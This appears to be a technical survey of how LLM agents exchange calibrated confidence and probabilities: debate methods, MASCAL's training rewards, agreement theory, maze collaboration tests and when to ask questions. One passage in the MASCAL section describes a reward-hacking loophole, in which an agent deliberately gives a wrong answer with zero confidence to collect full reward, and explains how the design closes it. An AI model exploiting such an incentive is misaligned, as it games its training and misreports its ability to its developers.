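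The models almost always gave high figures, so the researchers converted the figures to more widely spaced weights. For example, a confidence of 0.95 became a weight of 0.8, and 0.75 became 0.3. If two agents answer "yes" at 0.75 and one answers "no" at 0.95, "yes" wins by 1.50 to 0.95 with the original figures, but "no" wins by 0.8 to 0.6 with the weights.

Accuracy on 100 yes-or-no questions was 79.0% with confidence figures and 77.7% without them, a difference within the margin of error. Taking the most confident agent's answer gave 74.7%, compared with 77.1% for an ordinary majority vote.

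Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang (2024), in *DebUnc*, calculated uncertainty from token probabilities instead of asking the agents for it. To pass it on, they either wrote a confidence from 1 to 10 in the next prompt or adjusted the receiving model's attention so that text from confident agents counted for more. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. Their uncertainty measures had an AUROC of only about 0.62. To find out whether better figures would solve the problem, they tested a perfect measure, which gave 10 to every right answer and 1 to every wrong one.

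| What the agents received (Mistral-7B) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 53% |
| Calculated confidence, written in the prompt | 54% |
| Perfect confidence, written in the prompt | 57% |
| Perfect confidence, applied through attention | 67% |

A confidence figure that was always right added 14 points when applied through attention but only 4 when written as text, so the untrained agents made little use of the written figure.

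*Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025) tested whether adjusting the confidence figures helps. Its system, ConfMAD, takes a figure from the model's own statement or from the probability of its answer tokens, then adjusts it using the model's record on other questions. When GPT-4o mini and Phi-4 debated questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they scored 80.5% without figures, 80.1% with unadjusted token-based figures and 83.5% with adjusted ones.

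The unadjusted confidence figures became misleading during the debate. Lin and Hooi looked at cases where one model was right, the other was wrong, and their figures differed. The right model had the higher figure in 60.8% of these cases in the first round but only 27.3% in the next. Adjustment raised the two shares to 66.8% and 57.5%, but it didn't improve accuracy everywhere. In math debates between GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, accuracy with token-based figures was 71.9% unadjusted and 71.1% after the same adjustment.

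Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, went further by training the models with a method called DMAD. One reward encourages high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones, on a scale from 0 to 10. Another encourages the agent to answer correctly after reading the other agents' answers and confidence figures, so that it also learns how to use them.

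They support this with a simple mathematical model in which each agent moves its belief toward the mix of answers it reads. If an agent gives the right answer a 60% chance and 60% of the answers it reads are right, its belief stays the same on average. Now let the right answers carry an average weight of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.5. The weighted share of right answers is

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.71

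and the belief moves toward the truth. With the weights reversed, the share would be 0.48 and the belief would move away from it. The argument therefore assumes that confident answers are right more often, which is what the training has to bring about. In tests with two small models on six benchmarks, debates with trained confidence changed accuracy by between −0.1 and +6.2 points compared with a majority vote.

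Confidence figures from untrained agents are still unreliable. Lin, Lan and colleagues tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence in the later steps.

### How MASCAL adds a probability to a report

In a debate, every agent works on the same question and can compare answers. An agent in a chain often builds on the answer to a question it hasn't worked on. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, designed a method called MASCAL for this situation. An ordinary report from their upstream agent contains its subtask t, its answer a and supporting evidence e. MASCAL adds c, the estimated probability that the answer is correct:

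report = (t, a, e, c)

Each agent first completes its subtask and gives an answer. It then writes a short analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, and finishes with one of two special tokens, H for high confidence or L for low. The system ignores which token the agent picks. It reads the scores z that the model gave to the two tokens and converts the difference into a probability:

c = σ(z_H − z_L)

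As in UMAS, the function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The probability is 0.5 if H and L score equally, 0.80 if H scores 1.4 higher, and 0.20 if H scores 1.4 lower. Small changes to the model change this value smoothly, so training can correct it directly, which is harder with a number that the model writes out as text.

Fan and colleagues define the report without the written analysis, so the downstream agent receives a measure of how doubtful the answer is but not the reasons for the doubt.

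### Three training signals

The agents learn by reinforcement learning. An agent makes eight attempts at each question, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. Let Y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Three signals train different parts of the agent's output:

| Signal | Formula | What it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | Y | Reasoning, searches and answer |
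| Confidence reward | 1 − (Y − c)² | Written analysis |
| Direct probability loss | −[Y log c + (1 − Y) log(1 − c)] | The probability c itself |

Both rewards are zero if the output has the wrong format. The confidence reward, averaged over many correctly formatted answers, equals 1 minus the Brier score.

The squared reward favors honest confidence. If an agent is right with probability p and reports c, its expected reward is

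1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

Only the last term depends on c, and it is smallest when c equals p. The table compares several values of c reported by an agent that is right 70% of the time. It also includes a simpler reward, 1 − |Y − c|, which MASCAL does not use.

| Reported confidence | Squared reward | Simpler reward | Direct probability loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
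| 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.39 |

The simpler reward keeps rising as the agent exaggerates its confidence, while the squared reward is highest at a stated confidence of 0.70. The direct loss is also best at 0.70, but it penalizes near-certainty much more heavily.

If the confidence reward applied to the whole output, an agent could earn the full reward of 1 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. MASCAL avoids this incentive by using the confidence reward to train only the analysis, which comes after the answer.

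### Training the downstream agent to use the figure

Fan and colleagues split the training questions into two halves. They train the upstream agent on the first half, then freeze it and have it write reports for the second half. The downstream agent trains on those reports, so it sees the same kinds of mistakes and confidence figures that it will receive in use. If both agents trained at once, the meaning of "0.7" could change while the downstream agent was learning how to respond to it.

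The downstream agent trains on the same three signals, but MASCAL gives extra weight to the points where the agent responds to the figure. After each attempt, the system replaces the upstream figure with a marker saying that it is unavailable. It then recalculates the probability of every token the agent wrote:

Δ = log P(token with the figure) − log P(token without it)

s = tanh |Δ|

w = 1 + 0.5(s − average s)

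The function tanh converts the size of the change into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the upstream confidence is low and the downstream agent decides to run another search. The token that starts the search has a probability of 0.6 with the confidence figure and 0.2 without it, so Δ = log 3 and s = 0.8. If the average s in this attempt is 0.1, that token's weight is 1.35, and a token whose probability didn't change has a weight of 0.95.

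The weight multiplies the learning signal from the task reward. Training therefore reinforces the decision to search more strongly if the attempt does better than the others and discourages it more strongly if the attempt does worse, so the agent isn't rewarded merely for reacting. This step made training 3% to 14% longer and adds no work once the agents are in use.

### Accuracy with Qwen3-8B

Fan and colleagues started every agent from the same model, Qwen3-8B, and tested three arrangements. In sequential handoff, the upstream agent uses one search to answer part of a question, and the downstream agent can use up to two more searches to answer the whole question. In report fusion, two upstream agents answer the same part of a question, and the downstream agent combines their reports. In answer review, one agent solves a logic or math problem, and another keeps or corrects the solution.

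| Method | Sequential handoff | Report fusion | Logic review | Math review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained single agent | 50.5% | 50.5% | 71.5% | 72.8% |
| Trained team, no confidence figure | 47.5% | 54.8% | 73.9% | 72.9% |
| ConfMAD | 46.8% | 48.4% | 63.4% | 52.4% |
| DMAD | 49.8% | 50.1% | 69.5% | 65.3% |
| MASCAL | 59.0% | 61.5% | 76.6% | 78.7% |

In sequential handoff, a team of agents that sent no confidence figures scored lower than a single agent. MASCAL scored 11.5 points above that team and 8.5 above the single agent. The comparison with ConfMAD and DMAD is less informative, because both were designed for debates and ConfMAD does not retrain the model.

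The 59.0% is an average over three sets of questions, and MASCAL's advantage over a single agent varied greatly between them. On MuSiQue, which supplied the training questions, MASCAL scored 49.3% and the single agent 47.3%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, MASCAL scored 67.1% and the single agent 51.9%. The method clearly works beyond its training data, but the average is a poor guide to how much it would help on a new kind of question.

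The researchers also added the parts of MASCAL one at a time:

| Training | Sequential handoff | Report fusion | Logic review | Math review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 47.5% | 54.8% | 73.9% | 72.9% |
| Add confidence training, but send no figure | 53.3% | 56.2% | 73.9% | 76.0% |
| Send the figure | 55.5% | 57.3% | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Add extra weight where the receiver responds | 59.0% | 61.5% | 76.6% | 78.7% |

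In sequential handoff, half the improvement came from confidence training alone, before the agents exchanged any figures. Confidence training also raised the single agent's score on the same questions from 50.5% to 53.0%. In the handoff, sending the figure added 2.2 points, and teaching the receiver to respond to it added another 3.6. This fits DebUnc's result that a written figure was little help to agents that hadn't learned to use it.

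### Hiding the figure or replacing it with a random one

To test whether the downstream agent uses the confidence figure, Fan and colleagues took a fully trained system and changed only that figure in the report, either marking it as unavailable or replacing it with a random number.

| Figure the downstream agent sees | Sequential handoff | Report fusion | Logic review | Math review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
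| The real one | 59.0% | 61.5% | 76.6% | 78.7% |
| None | 50.0% | 55.0% | 76.3% | 77.4% |
| A random one | 49.3% | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.1% |

The agent also searched more or revised more answers when the real confidence figure was lower. In answer review, leaving out the figure did little harm, probably because the reviewer could check the whole solution. A random figure did more harm, lowering math accuracy by 5.6 points.

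In sequential handoff, sending the figure and learning to use it added 5.7 points to the 53.3% scored by the team that had confidence training but never received a figure. This gain is a fairer measure of the figure's value than the 9-point drop, which is larger because the agent had learned to depend on the figure. The other 3.3 points of the drop come from that dependence, because an agent that had learned to use the figure did worse without it than an agent that never had one. In report fusion, the 6.5-point drop consists of a 5.2-point benefit from the figure and 1.3 points from dependence.

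Answer review shows the opposite pattern. The fully trained logic reviewer still scored 76.3% with the confidence figure hidden, compared with 73.9% for the reviewer that never received one. Most of the benefit seems to come from training with the figure, and the agent kept that benefit without it. The hidden-figure test therefore exaggerates the figure's value in search tasks and understates it in logic review.

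A team of agents trained with confidence figures can come to depend on them, which is a practical risk for developers. If a software fault removes the figure, or someone replaces the upstream agent with a model whose 0.7 means something else, the team could do worse than one that never used figures. Hiding the figure in some training examples might reduce the risk, but Fan and colleagues did not test this.

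### How accurate the figures are

The next table gives calibration results for sequential handoff. The upstream columns cover answers to MuSiQue sub-questions, and the final columns are averages over all three question sets. In the written-number version, the agent writes its confidence as text, and the system does not use the two token scores.

| Method | Upstream Brier score | Upstream AUROC | Final Brier score | Final AUROC |
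|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained team | 0.150 | 0.767 | 0.411 | 0.653 |
| Trained team, no confidence figure | 0.158 | 0.789 | 0.450 | 0.627 |
| MASCAL with a written number | 0.144 | 0.653 | 0.302 | 0.697 |
| MASCAL | 0.097 | 0.866 | 0.195 | 0.818 |

Training for correct answers alone worsened the final Brier score to 0.450. At 47.5% accuracy, the team would have scored about 0.25 by reporting 0.475 every time and 0.525 by always reporting certainty, so its score was closer to that of constant certainty. MASCAL's 0.195 is better than the 0.242 it would get by always reporting its average accuracy of 59%, so its confidence figures distinguish between questions. The written confidence figure was least reliable on logic problems, where the upstream agent's AUROC was 0.501, about the same as guessing.

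Fan and colleagues argue that an uncalibrated figure can be worse than none. When they removed the direct probability loss, accuracy in report fusion fell from 61.5% to 51.8%, below the 54.8% of the trained team that sent no figure. In the other three tests, the version without this loss still beat that team. They also describe removing the loss as a change to the downstream agent's training. If so, the upstream figures stayed as well calibrated as before, and the result doesn't show what happens when an agent receives poorly calibrated ones. The random figures are better evidence for their claim, because they lowered accuracy more than hiding the figure did in every test, although the difference was below 1 point in the two search arrangements.

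### Longer chains, rechecking and remaining limits

The researchers also used the agents, without further training, on MuSiQue questions that require three or four linked facts. These questions involve two or three handoffs instead of one.

| Method | Three facts: accuracy | Three facts: Brier score | Four facts: accuracy | Four facts: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained team, no confidence figure | 32.4% | 0.521 | 17.2% | 0.674 |
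| MASCAL | 37.9% | 0.190 | 20.2% | 0.174 |

MASCAL remained ahead, but it got about four in five of the hardest questions wrong. Its low Brier score on those questions is less impressive than it looks, because a system that gets most answers wrong can score well by always reporting low confidence. A constant confidence of 0.202 would give a Brier score of 0.161. The AUROC of 0.756 is better evidence that MASCAL's confidence figures still separated right answers from wrong ones.

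A final confidence figure can help a system decide which answers to release. When MASCAL kept only the most confident 20% of its answers, 86% to 97% of them were correct, depending on the task. The figure was less useful for correcting doubtful answers, because the same agents could rarely fix them. In sequential handoff, sending the least confident 20% back for another round of search raised overall accuracy by 0.74 percentage points, or about one extra correct answer for every 27 rechecked. Choosing by confidence still worked better than choosing at random, since rechecking a random 20% lowered accuracy by 0.17 points.

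Smaller versions of Qwen3 also improved, from 40.0% to 46.8% with 1.7 billion parameters and from 41.1% to 51.2% with 4 billion. But all these agents have fixed roles and come from one model family, and Fan and colleagues have not tested teams that mix models from different developers. Training also requires access to the model's token scores and many questions with answers that a program can mark as right or wrong, unlike research summaries or design proposals.

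The probability also refers to the subtask as the upstream agent received it, so it can be high even when the request was incomplete, as in the sales-figure example. If training graded answers against what the planner meant instead of against the accounts, the researcher might learn to lower its confidence whenever a request omits the year.

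## Exchanging probabilities instead of decisions

In MASCAL, confidence figures go only from an agent that has finished a subtask to an agent that builds on the answer. Agents may also hold different evidence about a single decision and need several exchanges to make it. For example, two coding agents might each have read half the files of a program that is too large for one context window. Sending each other everything would defeat the purpose of splitting the files, so they need short messages that convey the important evidence.

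*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of short message. An agent can send only the action it currently thinks best, or a probability for each possible action. In a version of the paper's simplest example, two agents, Alice and Bob, each see one of two switches, and one action is right unless both switches are off. Suppose there is a 19% chance that both are off and a 27% chance of each of the other three combinations. If Alice's switch is on, the action is certain to be right. If it is off, the chance is 27/(19 + 27), or 59%. Alice recommends the same action either way, and so does Bob, so the team is right 81% of the time. If Alice sends "100%" or "59%" instead, Bob can work out whether Alice's switch is on, and the team is always right.

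### Agreement and accuracy

The idea comes from a theorem Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Suppose two people start from the same assumptions and update them correctly on different evidence. If each one's current probability is common knowledge (both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on), the two probabilities must be equal. They can reach agreement by taking turns stating and revising their probabilities. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that the length of this conversation doesn't depend on how much either of them knows.

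Real agents don't update perfectly, so *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) assumes a form of calibration instead of perfect reasoning. Over many conversations, the probabilities given by two such agents come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds, except in a fraction δ of the conversations. For a difference of 0.1 and a 10% failure rate, that is 1,000 rounds. This is a worst-case bound, so real conversations may be much shorter.

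Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, though. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of two agents checking whether a delivery matches an order. One has seen only the type of connector ordered, and the other only the type that arrived. If there are two equally common types, each agent gives a 50% chance of a match, whichever type it sees. The agents agree immediately and learn nothing, although telling each other the types would show whether the delivery is correct.

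Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, proved that agreement brings accuracy when the pieces of evidence are substitutes, meaning that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. The connector types are the opposite, because each is useless until combined with the other, and together they settle the answer. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, give a related condition for agents that learn from data. Whenever the combined evidence allows a better prediction than a constant guess, at least one agent's evidence alone must also allow a prediction that beats a constant guess, even if only slightly.

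Chu and Shen tested both situations. In one task, three agents each had a private sensor reading that was right 70% of the time, and all three saw the same inspection of a machine. Because the sensors err independently, a formula can combine the agents' odds without knowing the readings:

joint odds = (O₁ × O₂ × O₃) / O₀²

Here O₀ is the odds of a fault based on the shared inspection alone. Dividing by its square prevents the formula from counting the inspection three times. Suppose an inspection that is right 75% of the time indicates a fault, so O₀ is 3 to 1. If every sensor also indicates a fault, each agent reports odds of 7 to 1, and the joint odds are 343/9, or about 38 to 1. With two Qwen models as the agents, this method gave the exact answer for all 32 patterns of readings.

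The other task was to check whether a product matched an order's connector, capacity and temperature requirements. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while a model given the specifications themselves was right in all 60. Both Qwen models had reported their probabilities exactly, so better calibration could not have closed the gap.

### The chained-parity task

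Between these two extremes lie problems in which each piece of evidence changes the meaning of the next. Shi, Hussing and colleagues built a mathematical model of this, the chained-parity task. There are K hidden bits, b₁ to b_K, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Alice sees the odd-numbered bits and Bob the even-numbered ones. Let Sⱼ be the product of the first j bits, so that a −1 reverses the sign of everything after it. The probability that action 1 is right (and not action 0) is

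p* = 1/2 + α₁S₁ + α₂S₂ + … + α_K S_K

The weights α are positive numbers that both agents know. Neither agent can calculate p* alone, because every term after the first depends on bits from both.

For example, if three bits are +1, −1 and +1, with weights of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, the products are S₁ = +1, S₂ = −1 and S₃ = −1.

| Round | Speaker | Probability sent for action 1 | Action sent when only actions are allowed |
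|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70 | 1 |
| 2 | Bob | 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55 | 1 |
| 3 | Alice | 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45 | 1 |

When the agents send probabilities, Bob sees 0.70 and knows that the first bit is +1, since −1 would have given 0.30. He then combines it with his own bit to get S₂. Alice sees 0.55, infers S₂, adds the third bit and gets 0.45, so the team correctly chooses action 0.

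When they send only actions, Alice's first message still reveals the first bit. Bob's reply reveals nothing about the second bit, because his probability would be 0.85 if that bit were +1 and 0.55 if it were −1, and he would choose action 1 in either case. Alice therefore still puts the probability at 0.70 in the third round and repeats action 1.

The first theorem of Shi, Hussing and colleagues generalizes the left-hand conversation. Each probability message adds one new bit to what the agents jointly know, and after K rounds the last speaker knows p* exactly. Round k lowers the expected Brier score by αₖ². In the example, the score falls from 0.25 with no evidence to 0.21, 0.1875 and finally 0.1775, the best possible score. By the second theorem, if α₁ is greater than α₂, every action message repeats the first bit.

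With these weights, the action-only team picks the action less likely to be right whenever the second bit is −1 and the third is +1, which is a quarter of all cases. This lowers its accuracy only slightly, because in those cases its choice still has a 45% chance of being right, compared with 55% for the better action. Over all cases, the action-only team picks the right action 70% of the time and the other team 72.5%.

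The action-only conversation resembles what economists call herding, in which people may discount their own judgment after seeing what others chose. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) applies herding theory to agent teams. Bob, however, doesn't discount anything here. Bob's evidence lowers the probability from 0.70 to 0.55, but an action message can't show that change.

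Bob's bit is useless until Alice's first message arrives, so the pieces of evidence in this task are not substitutes. The exchange still succeeds because the first bit affects the probability by itself, which lets Bob then use his own. The connector problem has no piece of evidence that affects the probability by itself.

The first theorem also requires every combination of products to give a different probability, so that the probability identifies the evidence behind it. Weights of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on satisfy this, but by the tenth round the weight is about 0.0005. Language models tend to give round numbers, and an agent that rounds to whole percentages would lose the information carried by so small a weight. Small neural networks can learn to encode evidence this way, at least for a few rounds. Shi, Hussing and colleagues trained transformers (the type of network behind LLMs) on this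 task, and over five rounds their probability messages improved as predicted, while their action messages stopped improving.

### Calibration within a conversation

Ordinary calibration isn't enough for this kind of exchange. Suppose Bob says "70%" in 100 conversations and is right in 70 of them, but the record looks different once it is split by what Alice said just before:

| Alice's last message | Times Bob says 70% | Times Bob is right | Actual frequency |
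|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 90% | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Either | 100 | 70 | 70% |

Bob could produce this pattern by moving every estimate toward Alice's. For example, he would report 70% if he believed 90% and Alice had said 60%, or if he believed 50% and Alice had said 90%. Both reports would mislead Alice, even though Bob is calibrated overall.

Collina, Goel and colleagues therefore defined conversation calibration, which requires a probability to match the actual frequency even after taking the other agent's last message into account:

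Pr(action a is right | pₖ, pₖ₋₁) = pₖ(a)

Here pₖ is the current message and pₖ₋₁ is the previous one. The condition ignores anything sent before pₖ₋₁, so it is practical to check. If each agent rounds its probability to one of ten values, there are only 100 pairs to examine. An agent that reasons perfectly from correct assumptions satisfies the condition automatically.

### Correcting a biased report

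Shi, Hussing and colleagues model two common faults in an agent's report, overconfidence and deference to the previous speaker:

report = 1/2 + c(p − 1/2) + λ(q − 1/2)

Here p is the speaker's true belief and q is the previous message. The report is too extreme when c is above 1 and too mild when c is below 1. A positive λ pulls the report toward the previous speaker's side. An honest report has c = 1 and λ = 0.

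In the three-bit example, suppose Bob is somewhat underconfident (c = 0.8) and very deferential (λ = 0.9). His belief is 0.55 and Alice's message was 0.70, so he reports 0.50 + 0.04 + 0.18 = 0.72. Alice knows that an honest Bob could only have sent 0.55 or 0.85. If she assumes the nearer value, 0.85, she infers the wrong second bit and the final probability comes out at 0.95 instead of 0.45, so a modest distortion in one message makes the team almost certain of the worse action.

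If c and λ are known, solving the equation recovers the belief:

p = 1/2 + [(report − 1/2) − λ(q − 1/2)] / c

Here that gives 0.50 + (0.22 − 0.18)/0.8 = 0.55. In practice nobody knows c and λ, but a small program can learn the correction from records of earlier conversations, each containing the raw report, the previous message and the action that turned out to be right. Among conversations where Alice sent 0.70 and Bob reported 0.72, action 1 was right 55% of the time, so the program learns to replace 0.72 with 0.55. Shi, Hussing and colleagues prove that with enough data this recovers p for any positive c and any λ, provided that the previous message was correct. They therefore fit the corrections one round at a time. The agents respond to the corrected first-round messages, and those responses provide the data for the second round's correction.

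A correction needs the previous message as well as the report. With c = 1 and λ = 0.5, a report of 0.65 could mean a belief of 0.55 after a message of 0.70, or a belief of 0.75 after a message of 0.30. A correction based only on the report has to average over such cases. Nor can any correction recover a distinction that the speaker has erased. If Bob wrote 0.90 both when his belief was 0.55 and when it was 0.85, the best available replacement would be the average, 0.70.

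Unlike MASCAL, this method leaves the model itself unchanged, so it also works with commercial models whose internals are inaccessible.

### The maze task and the collaboration gap

Shi, Hussing and colleagues tested these ideas on a less artificial problem, adapted from *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025). Two agents must find a route through a maze on a six-by-six grid, where about 30% of the cells are walls. Each agent's map hides half the cells, but together the two maps show the whole maze. In the original task, the agents talk freely for up to 50 turns and must agree on every move.

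Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models. As controls, they gave a single agent either the full map or both partial maps. Half the models solved nearly every maze with the full map, and about a third did significantly worse with two partial maps. Almost all did worse again when two copies of the same model each had one partial map. Davidson and colleagues call this drop the collaboration gap. It was especially large for several small models distilled from larger ones (trained to imitate them).

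Many failures began with a missing definition. In one conversation, a Grok 3 agent gave positions as row and column without saying so, and its partner read them as column and row. The start and the goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same in either order, so nothing revealed the mistake at first.

OpenAI's o3 model usually opened by defining its coordinates, stating where it was and asking for the cells it couldn't see. The weaker GPT-4.1 mini explained only its symbols. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, the pair scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. This was partly because o3 tended to copy its partner's looser style. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of two weaker agents that finished the task without it, and helped more than bringing o3 in later.

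### Trained transformers in the maze

Shi, Hussing and colleagues narrowed the task so that the agents could send probabilities as messages. Every maze has one correct route from the top left corner to the bottom right. Each move is down, right, up or left, and one wrong move ends the attempt. At each step the agents exchange four messages about the next move.

They first trained small transformers from scratch on a dataset of two million examples. Each round used a newly trained network that saw one partial map and the previous network's message, so any improvement between rounds had to come from the messages. The share of mazes solved rose steadily over four rounds with probabilities and stagnated with actions. In one hard position, where the right move was down, the messages developed like this:

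| Round | Speaker | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | 39% | 49% |
| 2 | Bob | 89% | 11% |
| 3 | Alice | 99% | 1% |
| 4 | Bob | 99% | 1% |

Sending only the chosen action in the first round would have conveyed "right" but not how close the choice was. At every other step in this maze, one agent already knew the answer and two rounds were enough.

The researchers then distorted the messages with the formula for biased reports. Overconfidence made performance fall from round to round, with or without deference. A correction that used only the current report recovered much of the performance lost to overconfidence. When both faults were present, a correction that also used the previous message recovered nearly all of the lost performance.

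### Pretrained language models in the maze

The same researchers gave the task to four OpenAI models: GPT-5, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano. They fitted the corrections on 100 mazes and tested the agents on 30 others, with ten runs of each.

| Message | How the agent produces it | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Names one move | Baseline |
| Verbalized probabilities | Writes four numbers | Slightly more than the baseline for GPT-4.1 mini, about the same or fewer for the other three |
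| Corrected probabilities | The program adjusts the four numbers | At least twice as many as with verbalized probabilities, for all four models |
| Sampled probabilities | Answers ten times, and the program counts the moves | About as many as with corrected probabilities for GPT-4.1 mini, about as many as with verbalized ones for GPT-5.4 nano |
| Full response | Sends its whole answer, including any visible reasoning | Almost none for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 nano |

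The doubling requires only a small gain in accuracy per move, because a route has at least ten moves and one mistake ends the attempt. An agent that gets each move right 90% of the time completes ten moves in 35% of attempts, and raising its accuracy to 96.5% doubles that rate to 70%. Even with corrections, the LLMs solved far fewer mazes than the trained transformers.

Written probabilities often did no better than actions because they poorly reflected the model's uncertainty. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, remained overconfident in the second round. The receiving agent also had to interpret the numbers, which DebUnc had already found difficult for agents not trained to use them. Sampling avoids asking for a number but has its own biases. The probabilities estimated from GPT-5.4 nano's samples were highly overconfident except when all ten answers matched.

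Better communication may also explain only part of the gain from correction. Because the mazes run from the top left to the bottom right, the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. Shi, Hussing and colleagues tried a crude rule that replaced any forecast favoring up or left with 50% for down and 50% for right. For GPT-5.4 nano, this worked about as well as the learned correction, so most of the benefit probably came from knowing which moves are common. For GPT-5, the learned correction did slightly better than the rule after several rounds, which is the best evidence that an LLM used the finer differences between probabilities.

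The researchers also report that correction significantly lowered an error measure for conversation calibration in all four models. This is weaker evidence of better calibration than it seems, because the measure sorts pairs of four-number forecasts into hundreds of thousands of possible groups, and 30 mazes produce only a few hundred moves. Many moves must therefore be alone in their group. For those moves, the measure is the distance between one forecast and the outcome, so a more accurate forecast lowers it even if calibration is no better.

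The failure of full responses doesn't show that words are worse than numbers in general, because both models tested were small, the prompt told them to hurry, and they had only four messages per move. But longer messages can be too hard for a model to use. GPT-5.4 nano could handle the maze itself, since it solved more than 85% of the mazes when it saw the full map. Chu and Shen found a milder case in which a Qwen model was given a complete table of 1,024 entries in a compressed code and looked up the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases. When allowed more reasoning, it got all 25 right.

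### Conditions that ordinary teams rarely meet

Learning a correction requires known outcomes, as MASCAL's training does. A program can check every move in a maze immediately, but the outcome of a sales forecast may not be known for a year.

The correction also assumes that partners stay the same, because Shi, Hussing and colleagues fit it to a particular model, prompt and round. Collina, Goel and colleagues have a method that keeps adjusting and works with any partner, but it needs the correct answer after every conversation. Providing that answer is hard when agents from different companies meet only once, and Davidson and colleagues expect such teams to become common.

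The experiments by Shi, Hussing and colleagues covered only two agents, but in theory the approach extends to larger teams. Collina, Goel and colleagues show that it is enough for one central agent to be calibrated toward each of the others, and for each of them to be calibrated toward it. This would suit an orchestrator and its subagents.

When the missing evidence is short, sending the evidence itself may be simpler. Half of a maze, for example, is only 18 cells, and forcing agents to disclose a few facts nearly eliminated the failures in HiddenBench. Probabilities are more useful when the evidence is too long to send or the other agent can't read it, as with a medical scan held by an agent that works with images.

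Finally, every probability message needs a list of options that both agents already share. In the sales-figure example, the researcher could ask its question by sending 25% for each of the four combinations of year and currency, and the planner could answer with 100% for "2025, euros". But somebody would first have to notice that the year and currency were unspecified and write down the four options. If the planner also wanted sales without taxes, exchanging probabilities over those four options wouldn't reveal that.

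## Deciding when to ask, whom and what

An agent that notices it is missing information still has to decide whether to ask for it, because questions use tokens, delay the work and interrupt whoever has to answer. The standard rule in decision theory is to ask when the loss that the question is likely to prevent outweighs these drawbacks. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this idea, known as the value of information, to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

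### When a question pays

Let L be the loss from acting on a wrong reading of a request, q the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, c the cost of a question, and ε the chance that the reply is wrong. Guessing has an expected loss of qL. Asking and following the reply has an expected loss of c + εL. Asking is better when

q > c/L + ε

Suppose an agent loses 100 points for acting on a wrong reading and 5 for asking a question, and the reply is wrong 10% of the time. Asking then has an expected loss of 5 + 10 = 15 points, so it is better than guessing when the chance of guessing wrong exceeds 15%.

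| Chance that the guess is wrong | Expected loss from guessing | Expected loss from asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 15 | Guess |
| 15% | 15 | 15 | Either |
| 30% | 30 | 15 | Ask |
| 75% | 75 | 15 | Ask |

The last row matches the researcher in the sales-figure example, who had four equally likely readings of the planner's request.

*CAPTURE* (2026) proves a version of this rule for a choice between two labels. If a mistake counts as a loss of 1, an agent that always asks has an expected loss of c + ε, where c is the loss from asking and ε is the error rate of replies. It does better than any agent that never asks if even the best guesses are wrong at a rate higher than c + ε. The theorem assumes an error rate for replies, so it is not evidence of how accurate real replies are.

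An agent doesn't have to follow the reply, however. Suppose there are only two readings, the agent's guess has an 8% chance of being wrong, and the reply is still wrong 10% of the time. If the reply contradicts the guess, the guess still has a 56% chance of being right, because 0.92 × 0.10 is more than 0.08 × 0.90. The agent should keep its guess whatever the reply, so even a free question would be useless. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives the general formula:

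value of a question = E[V after the reply] − V now − cost

V is the expected result of the best choice available to the agent, and E averages over the possible replies. A question can have a positive value only if some reply would change the agent's beliefs, its permissions or the merits of its options.

The rule also shows why a fixed instruction such as "ask when you are less than 80% confident" works poorly across tasks. The right threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has agents weigh the expected benefit of each question against the effort it demands from the user. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned thresholds, with gains of up to 1.36 points of utility when questions demanded a lot of effort.

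### Stakes, delays and repliers

The next table changes one part of the worked case at a time.

| Situation | L | c | ε | Ask if the chance of guessing wrong exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 100 | 5 | 10% | 15% |
| Eight later steps build on the reading, each adding 50 to the loss | 500 | 5 | 10% | 11% |
| The question holds up the whole team | 100 | 20 | 10% | 30% |
| The agent needs three questions to get an answer | 100 | 15 | 10% | 25% |
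| The replier has not seen the brief | 100 | 5 | 50% | 55% |

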